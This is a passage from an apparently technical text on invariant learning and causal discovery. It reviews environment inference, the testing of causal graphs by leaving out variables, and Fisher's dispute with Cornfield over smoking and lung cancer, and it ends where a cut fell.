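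## Building artificial environments from one dataset

Invariant prediction needs a record of which environment each row came from, which is often missing. Suppose we pool the two training environments of the coloured digits without this record. Colour then matches the label in 85% of images, and shape matches it in 75%. Several methods try to reconstruct environments from such a pool or create new ones, but they can work only with information or assumptions from outside the pool.

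### Sorting images by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, train a reference model in the ordinary way. They keep this model fixed and search for the two-way split of the images that maximises its invariance penalty. Then they train a new model by invariant risk minimisation, treating the two parts as environments.

A simple way to divide the images is to separate those the reference model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. The table shows the result for a model that uses only colour and for one that uses only shape.

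| Reference model uses | Part | Share of images | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | model right | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| colour | model wrong | 15% | 0% | 75% |
| shape | model right | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| shape | model wrong | 25% | 85% | 0% |

When the colour model is used to split the data, colour is always right in one part and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation therefore drops colour and keeps shape. Colour's accuracy differs much more between these parts than between the original environments, where it was 90% and 80%. Creager and colleagues prove that no other split violates invariance more strongly for a model that uses only the unstable cue.

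On the coloured digits, their method reached 68.4% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 65.5% for invariant risk minimisation with the true environments and 13.8% for plain training. The first two figures differ by about as much as the uncertainty in each, so the safest conclusion is that the inferred environments worked as well as the true ones.

Creager and colleagues also tested photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most training images had the matching background, and only 56 showed a waterbird on land. Environment inference raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%. A method given the combinations reached 84.6%. Here the reference model worked better if its training stopped early, and they suspect this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

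### When the reference model uses the other cue

If the reference model relies on shape instead, as in the last two rows of the table, shape looks unstable and colour looks invariant, so the same procedure discards shape.

This can happen with a small change to the task. If 10% of the labels are flipped instead of 25%, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and colour 85%, so ordinary training favours shape. Creager and colleagues found that their method did better than invariant risk minimisation with the true environments when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Below 10%, their method failed, although ordinary training did well. When they replaced the reference model with one hand-coded to use only colour, the method worked at every noise level, but writing such a model requires knowing which cue is unstable.

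A simpler method deliberately trains the reference model to rely on the easy cue. It splits the data randomly into two halves and trains on one, with a loss that gives more weight to images the model already classifies confidently. After each pass, it moves the images the model classifies correctly into the training half and the rest into the other. Networks usually learn colour before shape, so the training half gradually fills with images in which colour matches the label.

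This can fix the failure on the task with 10% flipped labels, because colour is still easier to learn there even though it is less accurate. The method assumes that the easy cue is the unstable one. If colour were the stable cue, the method would discard it.

### Two explanations of the same pool

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that this problem affects every method that uses only the pooled images and labels. They describe two ways the pool could have arisen:

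| | Colour matches label in the two environments | Shape matches label in the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is the stable cue | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
| Colour is the stable cue | 85% and 85% | 80% and 70% |

In both cases, both cues are right in 63.75% of the pooled images, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. As with the earlier two worlds, the environment labels would show which cue is stable, but more pooled data would not.

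Lin and colleagues built both versions with real digit images. In each test environment, the unstable cue was right only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference discards colour in both versions, including the second, where it should be kept. Plain training uses colour even in the first version, where it should be discarded. Only the method with environment labels does well in both.

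Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that whenever a pool comes from a system with stable and unstable features, another system with different stable features produces the same pool. Environment inference still works when its assumption about the reference model happens to be true, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

### What side information is enough

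ZIN uses an extra variable Z recorded with each image, such as the time or place. It learns to split the data by Z in the way that most exposes unstable features. To measure this, it compares one shared classifier with separate classifiers for each part. If the separate classifiers do better, the features they use relate to the label differently in different parts, and training penalizes the model for using them.

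Z has to meet two conditions:

- Once the stable features are known, no split based on Z gives any further information about the label.
- For every unstable feature, some split based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the stable features if both conditions hold and can go wrong if either fails.

Suppose the coloured digits carry dates, and the first environment's images are all older than the second's. If shape is the stable cue, splitting the images by date shows colour's accuracy changing from 80% to 90% while shape's stays at 75%. If colour is the stable cue, the same split shows shape's accuracy changing while colour's stays the same. The dates therefore provide information about which cue is stable that the pooled data lack. Random serial numbers would fail the second condition, because any differences between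 groups split by serial number would be due to chance.

The first condition rules out splits based on the label. If all images with label 1 go into one part and all images with label 0 into the other, every cue appears unstable, including the right one. By the criterion of Creager and colleagues, this useless split is as good as the one that separates the images a colour model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

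Splitting by colour also fails, at least when shape is the stable cue. Among images with a high digit, 94% of the red ones have label 1, compared with only 35% of the green ones, so shape appears unstable. In general, the splitting variable Z must not be a direct cause or an effect of the label.

In one simulation, the stable feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The unstable one did so 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as Z, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst of four test environments, compared with 85.5% for invariant risk minimisation given the true halves as environments, 57.3% for plain training and 16.8% for environment inference. Environment inference did much better in another setting, reaching 59.4% against 64.7% for ZIN, so its results depend heavily on what the reference model learns.

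ZIN also helped on real data. Lin and colleagues trained it on houses built from 1900 to 1950 to predict their prices relative to others built in the same year, then tested it on newer houses. With the year of construction as Z, its mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for plain training and 0.45 for invariant risk minimisation with the training data split by hand into five ten-year periods.

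In the test on celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiles, which were correlated with gender in the training data. With one annotation as Z, accuracy in the worst test case was 47.6%, no better than plain training. Using seven annotations raised it to 67.3%, but one of them was "high cheekbones". Smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation may be an effect of the target, which the first condition forbids. The better result therefore does not clearly support the theory.

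*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that, even when the environments are known, recovering the stable features becomes statistically impossible if the environments differ too little.

### Detailed labels in one place and rough labels in several

Sometimes an analyst has detailed labels from only one environment but can cheaply get rough labels from others. Telling a bird from a reptile takes no expertise, while naming one of 300 species does. Toyota and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy*, use the rough labels to find stable features and the detailed ones to learn the actual task. They minimise

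loss on the detailed task in its one environment + λ · invariance penalty on the rough task across its environments.

Both tasks use the same representation of the image, so a feature that the penalty removes is also unavailable to the detailed task.

We still have to choose λ. Held-out rows with detailed labels come from only one environment, where an unstable feature helps. Toyota and Fukumizu therefore propose two forms of cross-validation that score each λ by its loss in the worst environment. The first uses the detailed loss where detailed labels exist and the rough loss elsewhere.

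The second corrects for the fact that the rough task is easier. If a model gives the digits 5 to 9 a total probability of 0.8, and 7 has 60% of that, the probability of 7 is 0.48. With the usual logarithmic loss,

−ln 0.48 = −ln 0.8 − ln 0.6.

The detailed loss is the rough loss plus the loss from choosing within the rough class. The second scheme estimates this extra loss for each rough class in the environment with detailed labels. In each of the other environments, it weights these estimates by how common each rough class is and adds them to the rough loss.

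Suppose the extra loss is 1.00 everywhere. One model relies on colour, which matches 90% of the rough labels in the first environment but 50% in the second. The other model relies on shape, which matches 75% in both.

| | Model that uses colour | Model that uses shape |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed loss in the first environment | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Rough loss in the second environment | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Score under the first scheme | 1.33 | 1.56 |
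| Corrected loss in the second environment | 2.20 | 1.56 |
| Score under the second scheme | 2.20 | 1.56 |

The first scheme picks the colour model, because even that model's high rough loss in the second environment is lower than the detailed loss in the first. The second scheme, with its correction, picks the shape model. If colour were wrong most of the time in the second environment, both schemes would pick shape. This fits Toyota and Fukumizu's theory, in which the second scheme works with smaller differences between environments than the first needs.

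The schemes were tested on coloured digits with two sets of labels. Ten detailed labels identified the individual digits, and two rough labels separated low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were wrong. The detailed labels came from one environment and the rough labels from five.

| Method | How λ was chosen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 43.3% |
| Rough labels added | pooled validation | 50.0% |
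| Rough labels added | leave one environment out | 46.0% |
| Rough labels added | first new scheme | 60.6% |
| Rough labels added | second new scheme | 61.8% |
| Rough labels added | validation on the test environment | 65.7% |
| Plain training on grey images | – | 71.5% |

The second scheme came within four points of the best available choice of λ. But one of the five environments with rough labels had the same colour rule as the test environment, so the task was easier than predicting in a completely new environment.

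The choice of λ mattered less for ordinary photographs. On a task with 17 classes, both new schemes reached 55.6% and pooled validation reached 54.4%, while plain training reached 35.7%. Most of the improvement came from adding the rough labels, which again covered images from the test environment.

An unstable feature can also go undetected with rough labels. If parrots and sparrows appear against different backgrounds in the detailed data, but those backgrounds are equally common for birds and reptiles in every environment, the rough task does not reveal that the background is unreliable. The correction would not help, because it assumes the loss within each rough class is the same in every environment.

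### Other sources of outside information

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) brings in outside information by transforming the data to create environments. It learns which transformations to use while training the predictor. For the coloured digits, each transformation sets the share of images with the wrong colour.

Their version of invariant risk minimisation reached 72.3% in the test environment, compared with 66.8% for the usual version trained on environments with 10% and 20% wrong colours. But the usual version reached 72.2% when the training environments were chosen to have 20% and 80% wrong colours. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from changing the colours. An analyst who chooses to vary colour and leave shape alone has already assumed that shape is the stable predictor, which the pooled data alone cannot show.

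Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify the family of transformations. For the bird photographs, they also used accuracy on the worst group of validation images to decide when to stop training, which requires knowing which group each image belongs to. With the smaller of their two networks, learning the transformations left the worst-group accuracy of the method that minimises the largest loss unchanged at 78.0%.

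Repeated measurements can be another source of information about environments. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) uses trajectories, which are series of measurements of a system over time. The environments and their number are unknown, but the method assigns each whole trajectory to one environment. The analyst therefore knows at least that measurements in the same trajectory share an environment, whereas no such grouping is known for the pooled digits.

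*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the predictors in tabular industrial data into stable ones and ones that describe the setting, such as a machine's operating conditions. It groups rows with similar settings into artificial environments and penalises differences in loss between them. The division of the predictors supplies the information from outside the dataset. If a variable caused by the target were classed as a setting variable, the environments could mislead in the same way as a split by colour.

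Cao and colleagues' full method raised accuracy on a gas-sensor task from 64.8% to 69.1%. It also generates synthetic rows and reweights the data, so this result does not isolate the benefit of the artificial environments. They assume that the relation between all the predictors and the target stays the same, which is not true of the coloured digits.

Medical scans also often lack useful environment labels. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, outline organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans without inferring environments. They use features from anatomix, an existing network trained entirely on synthetic images. These features change little between scanners and types of scan. The outside information comes from anatomix's training, which determined which differences between scans the features ignore.

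Their method, MaskGen, gives a new model both the raw scan and these features. During training it hides randomly chosen inputs so that the model cannot rely on the raw scan alone. Results are Dice scores, where 100 means the predicted and true outlines coincide. For abdominal organs, with CT scans for training and MRI scans for testing, MaskGen scored 67.5 and plain training 57.4. With only five training patients, MaskGen scored 53.4 and plain training 5.4.

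MaskGen had the best average rank of ten methods across six datasets, although another method beat it by four points on one of them. Using the stable features alone gave less consistent results, because those features leave out useful detail in the raw scan. Diaz and colleagues therefore argue against discarding everything that varies between environments.

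## Testing causal models by leaving out variables

The methods that build artificial environments regroup the rows of a dataset. Another approach keeps all the rows and varies the columns. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024) argue that a causal model should remain valid when some variables are removed, just as a predictor should predict well on held-out rows. If an algorithm infers a causal graph from ten variables, its conclusions should not change when it gets only five of them.

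The algorithms being tested are causal discovery algorithms, which take data from one observational distribution and return a causal graph. They need strong assumptions to do this.

### Direction from a single distribution

As in the hospital example, normally distributed X and Y fit a linear model in either direction. With other distributions, often only one direction fits. Suppose X and N are independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and leaves the residual N, which is −1 or 1 equally often whatever X is. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 0.5 and these residuals:

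| Y | X | Residual X − 0.5Y |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The residual is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, since it is always 0 when Y is −2 or 2. A linear model with Y as the cause would need noise independent of Y, so only X → Y fits.

This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Two weighted sums of independent non-normal variables can be independent of each other only if no variable appears in both. In the backward regression, X and N appear in both Y and the residual. Normal variables are the exception, because uncorrelated sums of independent normal variables are always independent.

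This method can also reveal a hidden confounder. Let X = Z + N₁ and Y = Z + N₂, with Z hidden and all three sources non-normal. The residual Y − αX contains Z unless α = 1 and contains N₁ unless α = 0, so no α makes it independent of X. The backward regression fails for the same reason. But in the earlier example of two worlds with the same data, X equals Z exactly, so the residual Y − X is independent of X in both worlds. Methods of this kind exclude such cases by assuming that every variable has its own noise.

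The linear model with non-normal noise is called LiNGAM. The DirectLiNGAM algorithm for this model looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when the other variables are regressed on it. It puts this variable first in the causal order, repeats the search among the rest, and then uses a form of lasso to pick each variable's direct causes from the variables that precede it. A second algorithm, repetitive causal discovery (RCD), also allows for hidden confounders and marks the pairs of variables they affect.

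Other assumptions can also identify the causal direction. In *Correcting Confounding via Random Selection of Background Variables*, Chen, Minorics and Janzing (2022) mention nonlinear effects with additive noise, Y = f(X) + N, where under mild conditions no model of the same form fits from Y to X. They also mention linear systems with normal noise of equal variance in every equation.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) object in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that such assumptions are often untestable and that researchers tend to choose them by convention. Even when the data meet a method's assumptions, another method may be more accurate. In a simulation with 50 variables and 1,000 rows, the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, yet it recovered randomly generated graphs less accurately than FLOP, an algorithm designed for normal noise. On simple chains of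 variables, DirectLiNGAM was more accurate. An analyst with real data therefore has good reason to want a check that does not require knowing the true graph.

### Contradictions between overlapping sets of variables

Faller and colleagues illustrate their test with the PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from independences between variables. If two variables are independent of each other but each is statistically dependent on a third, PC draws an arrow from each of them to the third. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the data are faithful to the graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph requires it.

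Suppose X and Z₁ both affect Y, and Z₂ affects X. Suppose also that Z₂ changes only the size of X and not its sign, while Y responds only to the sign. Then Z₂ and Y are independent although Z₂ affects X and X affects Y, so the data violate faithfulness. PC now gives different answers for two sets of variables:

| Variables | Independent pair | PC's graph | Effect of setting X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
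| X, Y, Z₁ | X and Z₁ | X → Y ← Z₁ | p(y \| do(x)) = p(y \| x) |
| X, Y, Z₂ | Y and Z₂ | Y → X ← Z₂ | p(y \| do(x)) = p(y) |

X and Y are dependent, so the two answers cannot both be right. Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the independence of Y and Z₂ is a property of the distribution rather than a chance feature of the sample. With enough rows, PC returns the same two graphs on every fold.

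Faller and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's assumptions hold for every set of variables and the data are unlimited, the graphs it produces for those sets are compatible. Incompatible graphs therefore mean that an assumption is false or the sample is too small. The graph for the full set of variables may still be correct, but the analyst has less reason to trust it.

Two scores measure incompatibility between the graphs. The interventional score is based on pairs of variables for which at least one graph allows the causal effect to be calculated. It is the share of these pairs for which the graphs give significantly different effects or not all the graphs allow the calculation. The graphical score is the number of edges that differ between the graph learned without certain variables and the full graph after those variables are removed. Only the interventional score requires a linear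 model.

The main simulation ran RCD on 100 datasets that met its assumptions, each with 1,000 rows, and compared the full graph with graphs for 40 random sets of five variables. There were many incompatibilities even under these favourable conditions. The interventional score had a partial correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the full graph, after adjustment for the true graph's density.

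They then used the incompatibility scores to choose between two significance thresholds for an algorithm, or between two algorithms. The GES algorithm searches for the graph with the best statistical score. The table shows how often the choice with the lower incompatibility score produced a graph with fewer wrong edges than the alternative, and how often it produced one with more.

| Choice | Score | Fewer errors | More errors |
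|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds for RCD | interventional | 68% | 28% |
| Two thresholds for RCD | graphical | 69% | 27% |
| Two thresholds for PC | graphical | 58% | 27% |
| PC or GES | graphical | 43% | 25% |
| PC or GES | interventional | 28% | 40% |

The scores work less well for PC and GES, perhaps partly because of the test itself. Removing a variable can turn it into a hidden confounder, and both methods require that there are none. An incompatibility may then appear even if the graph for all the variables is correct.

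A graph with fewer wrong edges can still get more causal effects wrong. When Faller and colleagues judged PC's thresholds by how many effects the resulting graph gets wrong, the graphical score picked the better threshold in about 33% of datasets and the worse one in about as many. This result is more worrying than those in the table for an analyst who wants to know what an intervention would do.

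*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) notes that running a discovery algorithm many times can be slow, since its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. It offers a check on the coherence of PC's own results that needs no further runs or independence tests, and recommends using this check together with the repeated runs.

### Predicting a relation that the algorithm has not seen

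An analyst can't tell from either score how much incompatibility is too much. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024) address this in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* by replacing the comparison with a prediction that can be judged against a baseline. They hide the relation between two variables, predict it from causal graphs learned without it, and then check the prediction against the data.

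Take the chain X → Z → Y, with Z = X + N and Y = Z + N′, where X, N and N′ are independent and non-normal and have variance 1. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out Y and run the algorithm on X and Z. It returns X → Z.
2. Leave out X and run the algorithm on Z and Y. It returns Z → Y.
3. Combine the two graphs. A direct arrow from X to Y would make X a common cause of Z and Y, and the second graph would then have shown confounding. Acyclicity and the two known arrows rule out the other possibilities, so the full graph must be X → Z → Y.
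4. Predict the relation between X and Y. In this graph, X tells us nothing more about Y once Z is known, so P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | z)P(z | x). In practice, the analyst fits a regression of Y on Z, uses it to fill in values of Y in the data on X and Z, and relates those values to X.
5. Compare the prediction with the rows that contain both X and Y.

The correlation is 0.71 between X and Z and 0.82 between Z and Y. The product of these two correlations, 0.58, correctly predicts the correlation between X and Y.

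Now suppose X also lowers Y directly, so that Y = Z − X + N′. Leaving X out makes it a hidden confounder of Z and Y. An algorithm that assumes no hidden confounders might still return Z → Y, now with a slope of 0.5. The test would then predict a slope of 0.5 for Y on X, but the true slope is 0, because X's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through Z. The comparison in step 5 would reveal this error.

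### Why probability theory is not enough

Data on X with Z and on Y with Z do not determine how X and Y are related. To prove this, Schkoda and colleagues write X as a function of Z and a noise term N_X, and Y as a function of Z and a noise term N_Y, both uniform between 0 and 1. The two datasets determine the functions but not how N_X and N_Y are related. The datasets are the same whether N_Y = N_X, which makes X and Y positively correlated among cases with the same Z, or N_Y = 1 − N_X, which makes them negatively correlated.

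For normal variables with the correlations from the chain, the correlation between X and Y could be anything from 0.17 to 0.99. Schkoda and colleagues also state that even its sign is always ambiguous, but their proof establishes this only for the correlation among cases with the same Z. Here the overall correlation cannot be negative. The range is still wide, and an assumption about causes narrows it to 0.58. The directions of the arrows matter too, because if the algorithm had found only that Z is linked to both X and Y, step 3 could not have ruled out a direct link between X and Y.

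One can also pick a value from the range without causal reasoning. Schkoda and colleagues do this with the maximum-entropy distribution, which fits both datasets and adds as little further structure as possible. X and Y are independent given Z in this distribution, so it also predicts 0.58 for the chain. The correct prediction in step 4 is therefore no evidence that the algorithm found the right graph.

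The two predictions differ for another graph, in which Y is a common cause of X and Z, with X = Y + N and Z = Y + N′, and Y and the noise terms all have variance 1. When Y is left out, the algorithm should detect that a hidden cause links X and Z. If the analyst also knows that the full graph has only two arrows, the graph must be X ← Y → Z. In a linear model, the correlation between X and Y is then the correlation between X and Z divided by that between Y and Z, or 0.5/0.71 ≈ 0.71. This is correct, while the maximum-entropy prediction is 0.5 × 0.71 ≈ 0.35.

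This test is rarely possible with only three variables. Of the twelve possible graphs with two arrows, only two can be identified from the graphs for pairs of variables and also give a better prediction than the baseline.

The method can also use additional variables. If X causes C in the graph without Y, then any direct arrow between X and Y would make Y either a cause of C or confounded with C in the graph without X. If Y is neither in that graph, X and Y have no direct link. Their direct causes, provided they are unconfounded, can then take the place of Z in step 4. The method averages the errors over all suitable pairs and abstains if there are none. For a fair comparison, the baseline uses random sets of variables of the same size.

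### Results and abstentions

In simulations, the predictions generally beat the baseline when they were based on the true graphs for each reduced set of variables. Schkoda and colleagues then used DirectLiNGAM and RCD to learn the graphs from the data. The full datasets had ten variables for DirectLiNGAM and five for RCD, which is slower. Prediction errors rose with the number of errors in the learned graphs, and the correlation was significant for both algorithms.

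With 5,000 rows for learning, the method abstained in 23% of cases for DirectLiNGAM and 3% for RCD. As the sample size increased, the abstention rate rose for one algorithm and fell for the other.

| Rows for learning | DirectLiNGAM: wrong edges per graph | DirectLiNGAM: abstentions | RCD: wrong edges per graph | RCD: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3 | 0.3% | 4.0 | 52% |
| 500 | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 | 37% |
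| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1% | 1.5 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 6.5 | 23% | 0.3 | 3% |

With few rows, RCD attributes nearly every dependence to hidden confounding and produces almost no directed edges, so there is usually nothing to test. DirectLiNGAM always assigns directions, but its graphs stop improving after about 1,000 rows, probably because leaving out a variable creates hidden confounders that it cannot represent. DirectLiNGAM abstained least when its graphs were worst, so a low abstention rate does not indicate accuracy.

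Schkoda and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the hidden correlation from pairs of datasets, without giving it a rule. It beat the baseline in most cases. However, the training data came from simulated causal systems with three variables and two arrows, so the network could learn its causal assumptions from them.

The results on two real datasets are less encouraging. One contains 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in cells, and the other describes plant diversity and productivity on 1,126 plots of land. For each dataset, Schkoda and colleagues also tested the causal graph that the original researchers proposed.

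| Data | DirectLiNGAM | Its baseline | Proposed graph | Its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell proteins | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Plant diversity | 0.403 | 0.376 | 0.354 | 0.436 |

DirectLiNGAM did slightly worse than the baseline on both datasets. RCD marked almost every pair as confounded, so the method always abstained. The researchers conclude that neither algorithm suits these data. The proposed plant graph clearly beat its baseline, which is some evidence in its favour. The proposed protein graph, which other researchers have disputed, only matched its baseline.

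### Random sets of background variables

Chen and colleagues remove variables for a different purpose, to learn whether X affects Y or a hidden cause accounts for the association. They already know that Y does not cause X, for example from the time order. They have many background variables, such as economic indicators, which may be linked to the hidden cause.

Their method regresses Y on X together with a small random set of background variables, and repeats this with many other sets. This imitates having several datasets that recorded different background variables. Each regression gives a coefficient for X that equals the causal coefficient plus an error from confounding. The error depends on which background variables were left out, so if it varies around zero, averaging the coefficients removes it. To measure how much the coefficients b₁, …, b_m vary, Chen and colleagues use

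V = 1 − (average of the bⱼ)² / (average of the bⱼ²).

V is 0 if all coefficients are equal and 1 if they average to zero. With unlimited rows and a growing number of background variables, V approaches 0 if X affects Y and a positive number if it does not. (The abstract of the paper states this the wrong way round.)

The proof assumes that the effects of the background variables on Y have no preferred direction, much like the random coefficients in Janzing's model. It also assumes that the strength of the confounding is limited and that the background variables are not effects of X or Y.

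A simple case shows why the symmetry is needed. Suppose a hidden cause raises X and each of 100 background variables by the same amount, and each background variable raises Y by 1 per unit. X has no effect on Y, and the hidden cause and all noise terms have variance 1. If we regress Y on X and any eight background variables, the coefficient of X is 9.2 whichever eight we choose. V is therefore 0, even though confounding accounts for the entire association between X and Y.

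If half the background variables lower Y instead, the coefficient depends on the selection. With six that raise Y and two that lower it, the coefficient is −0.4, and with the numbers swapped it is 0.4. Over many selections, the average coefficient is close to zero and V is close to 1, as it should be. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry fails if many background variables influence the target positively, as the pixels do in the light-sensor experiment.

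The simulations that satisfied the symmetry assumption used 1,000 background variables, 100 rows and 1,000 random sets of ten variables. They compared the paper's test with others at the 5% level, first with all background variables available and then with 700 of them hidden.

| Test | False alarms, all available | Effects detected, all available | False alarms, 700 hidden | Effects detected, 700 hidden |
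|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random background sets | 5.3% | 81.7% | 4.0% | 80.1% |
| Test based on ridge regression | 2.6% | 79.9% | 3.3% | 72.8% |
| Janzing and Schölkopf's test | 17.2% | 12.6% | 17.7% | 13.8% |

The new test had a clear advantage over the ridge-based one only when many variables were hidden. The ridge-based test also works without the symmetry assumption, but it does not account for hidden confounders. Janzing and Schölkopf's test uses no background variables.

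Chen and colleagues also analysed the test scores of American high-school pupils. With ordinary least squares, the scores were significantly associated with the distance from school to a four-year college (p ≈ 10⁻⁶). The new method gave a p-value of 0.970 for distance, while the parents' education was significant with both methods. The result for distance is plausible, because distance may reflect the type of school. But nobody knows the true effect, and a high p-value does not show that it is zero. The analysis also did not test the random selection of background variables, because the researchers split the pupils into 20 groups by the manufacturing wage in their state.

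### Passing the test without knowing anything

An algorithm can be perfectly self-compatible and still useless. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each variable is. It draws an arrow from each variable to every variable with higher entropy, and adds a hidden confounder between each pair. Removing a variable does not change the order of the others, so the graphs are always consistent with each other. They never imply conflicting effects, because no effect can be calculated when every pair is confounded.

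Without the hidden confounders, the same algorithm almost always fails. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are in order of entropy. If the algorithm is given only X₂ and X₃, its model implies that setting X₂ has the same effect on X₃ as observing it, p(x₃ | x₂). If X₁ is included, the model makes it a common cause of the other two, and the effect becomes Σ p(x₃ | x₂, x₁)p(x₁), summed over the values of X₁. These expressions differ for almost every distribution. The ordering is equally arbitrary with or without hidden confounders, but only the version without them can produce causal claims that contradict one another.

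This also happens with real algorithms. On the protein data, RCD had a perfect interventional score of 0 but the most wrong edges of the four methods tested, 84 compared with 20 for the best. Probably none of the effects in its full graph could be calculated. The graphical score was less misleading here, because it was poor for RCD and best for the two methods with the fewest errors.

Passing the test is more informative when the graphs make risky predictions. If an algorithm finds an unconfounded arrow from X₁ to X₂ and another from X₂ to X₃, then X₁ and X₃ must be independent given X₂. Most joint distributions of the three variables would violate this independence, so observing it supports the model. But a wrong graph may make the same prediction, as the chain X → Z → Y and the maximum-entropy baseline did.

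Without faithfulness, causal claims about pairs of variables may never contradict one another. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, consider lists that give a direction and a linear coefficient for every pair. They prove that any list without cycles fits exactly one joint linear model if hidden confounders are allowed. The only remaining test is whether that model is plausible.

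In one example, three variables have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5. Someone claims that X₁ affects X₂, X₁ affects X₃ and X₂ affects X₃, each with a total effect of 0.5. Each claim fully explains its pair's correlation. But in the joint model, X₁ is also a common cause of X₂ and X₃, which adds 0.125 to their correlation. A hidden confounder would have to contribute exactly −0.125 to bring the total back to 0.5.

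Jahn and Janzing consider such a coincidence implausible. Their score is negative when the joint model needs more confounding than the separate claims do, and they treat a negative score as evidence against the list. A positive score is inconclusive, because a wrong model can be plausible too. They applied the score to language models' causal claims about socioeconomic indicators and found that it varied widely and correlated strongly with the models' general performance.

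*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes to calibrate discovery methods on problems where the causal answer is known, for example from randomised trials. Researchers would also have to state which family of problems the calibration covers. Such calibration provides the outside check that self-compatibility lacks, but only where someone has already done the experiments.

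## Smoking, lung cancer and the strength a hidden cause would need

Most of the single-distribution methods discussed so far produce one graph or one set of coefficients. An analyst can instead report every effect consistent with the data.

With no assumptions about hidden causes, that range is wide. Cheryl ate a banana on 26% of days, and 17% of all days had both a banana and a migraine. Nobody knows whether she would have had a migraine on the other 74% of days if she had eaten a banana. Her migraine rate could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 91% if she ate one every day, and from 9% to 35% if she never ate one. The true rate is 26% in both cases.

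Jiang, Wei and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding*, give the general formula, which goes back to Tian and Pearl:

P(y, x) ≤ p(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(y′, x)

Here y′ means that y does not happen. The effect of the banana, the difference between the two migraine rates, lies between −18 and +82 percentage points. When X and Y each have two values, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. So observational data on X and Y can never rule out that X has no effect, unless the analyst assumes limits on the hidden cause. The 1950s dispute over smoking produced a way to set such limits.

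### Fisher's genetic hypothesis

By the late 1950s, large studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. In one, Hammond and Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months and found that the risk was 10.73 times as high for cigarette smokers as for non-smokers (95% interval 8.02 to 14.36).

In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher reprinted letters offering two other explanations. An early stage of the cancer might make people want to smoke, or a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer. The second is like Cheryl's situation, with genes in place of potassium. Smoking would predict lung cancer equally well in held-out data under either hypothesis.

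Fisher supported the genetic link to smoking with twins. Identical twins share their genes, and their smoking habits differed less often.

| Twin pairs | Pairs | Clearly different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, fraternal | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| London data, mostly female, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| London data, mostly female, fraternal | 18 | 9 (50%) |

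Only four of the 27 identical London pairs separated at or soon after birth differed in their smoking, which counts against critics' suggestion that identical twins copy each other more. The data are decent evidence that genes affect smoking, but they do not show that the same genes affect lung cancer. Fisher inferred that from other cancers and from mice. He also thought genes might explain why inhaling was less common among lung-cancer patients than among other people.

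One objection to the genetic hypothesis was that genes could not explain the steep rise in lung cancer over a few decades. Fisher agreed, but saw no reason why the rise and the difference between smokers and non-smokers must have the same cause. In 1971 the Royal College of Physicians still gave the rise as its chief reason for rejecting the hypothesis. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, disputed this, because recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in both sexes although women took up cigarettes some 30 years later than men. Such arguments depend on how well doctors diagnosed lung cancer early in the century.

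In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues argued that the association between smoking and lung cancer was too large to come from some other agent that merely accompanies smoking.

### The Cornfield inequality

Suppose Fisher is right and smoking has no effect. A share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry a certain genotype. Carriers get lung cancer with probability r₁ and everyone else with the lower probability r₀, whether or not they smoke. The observed risk ratio is then

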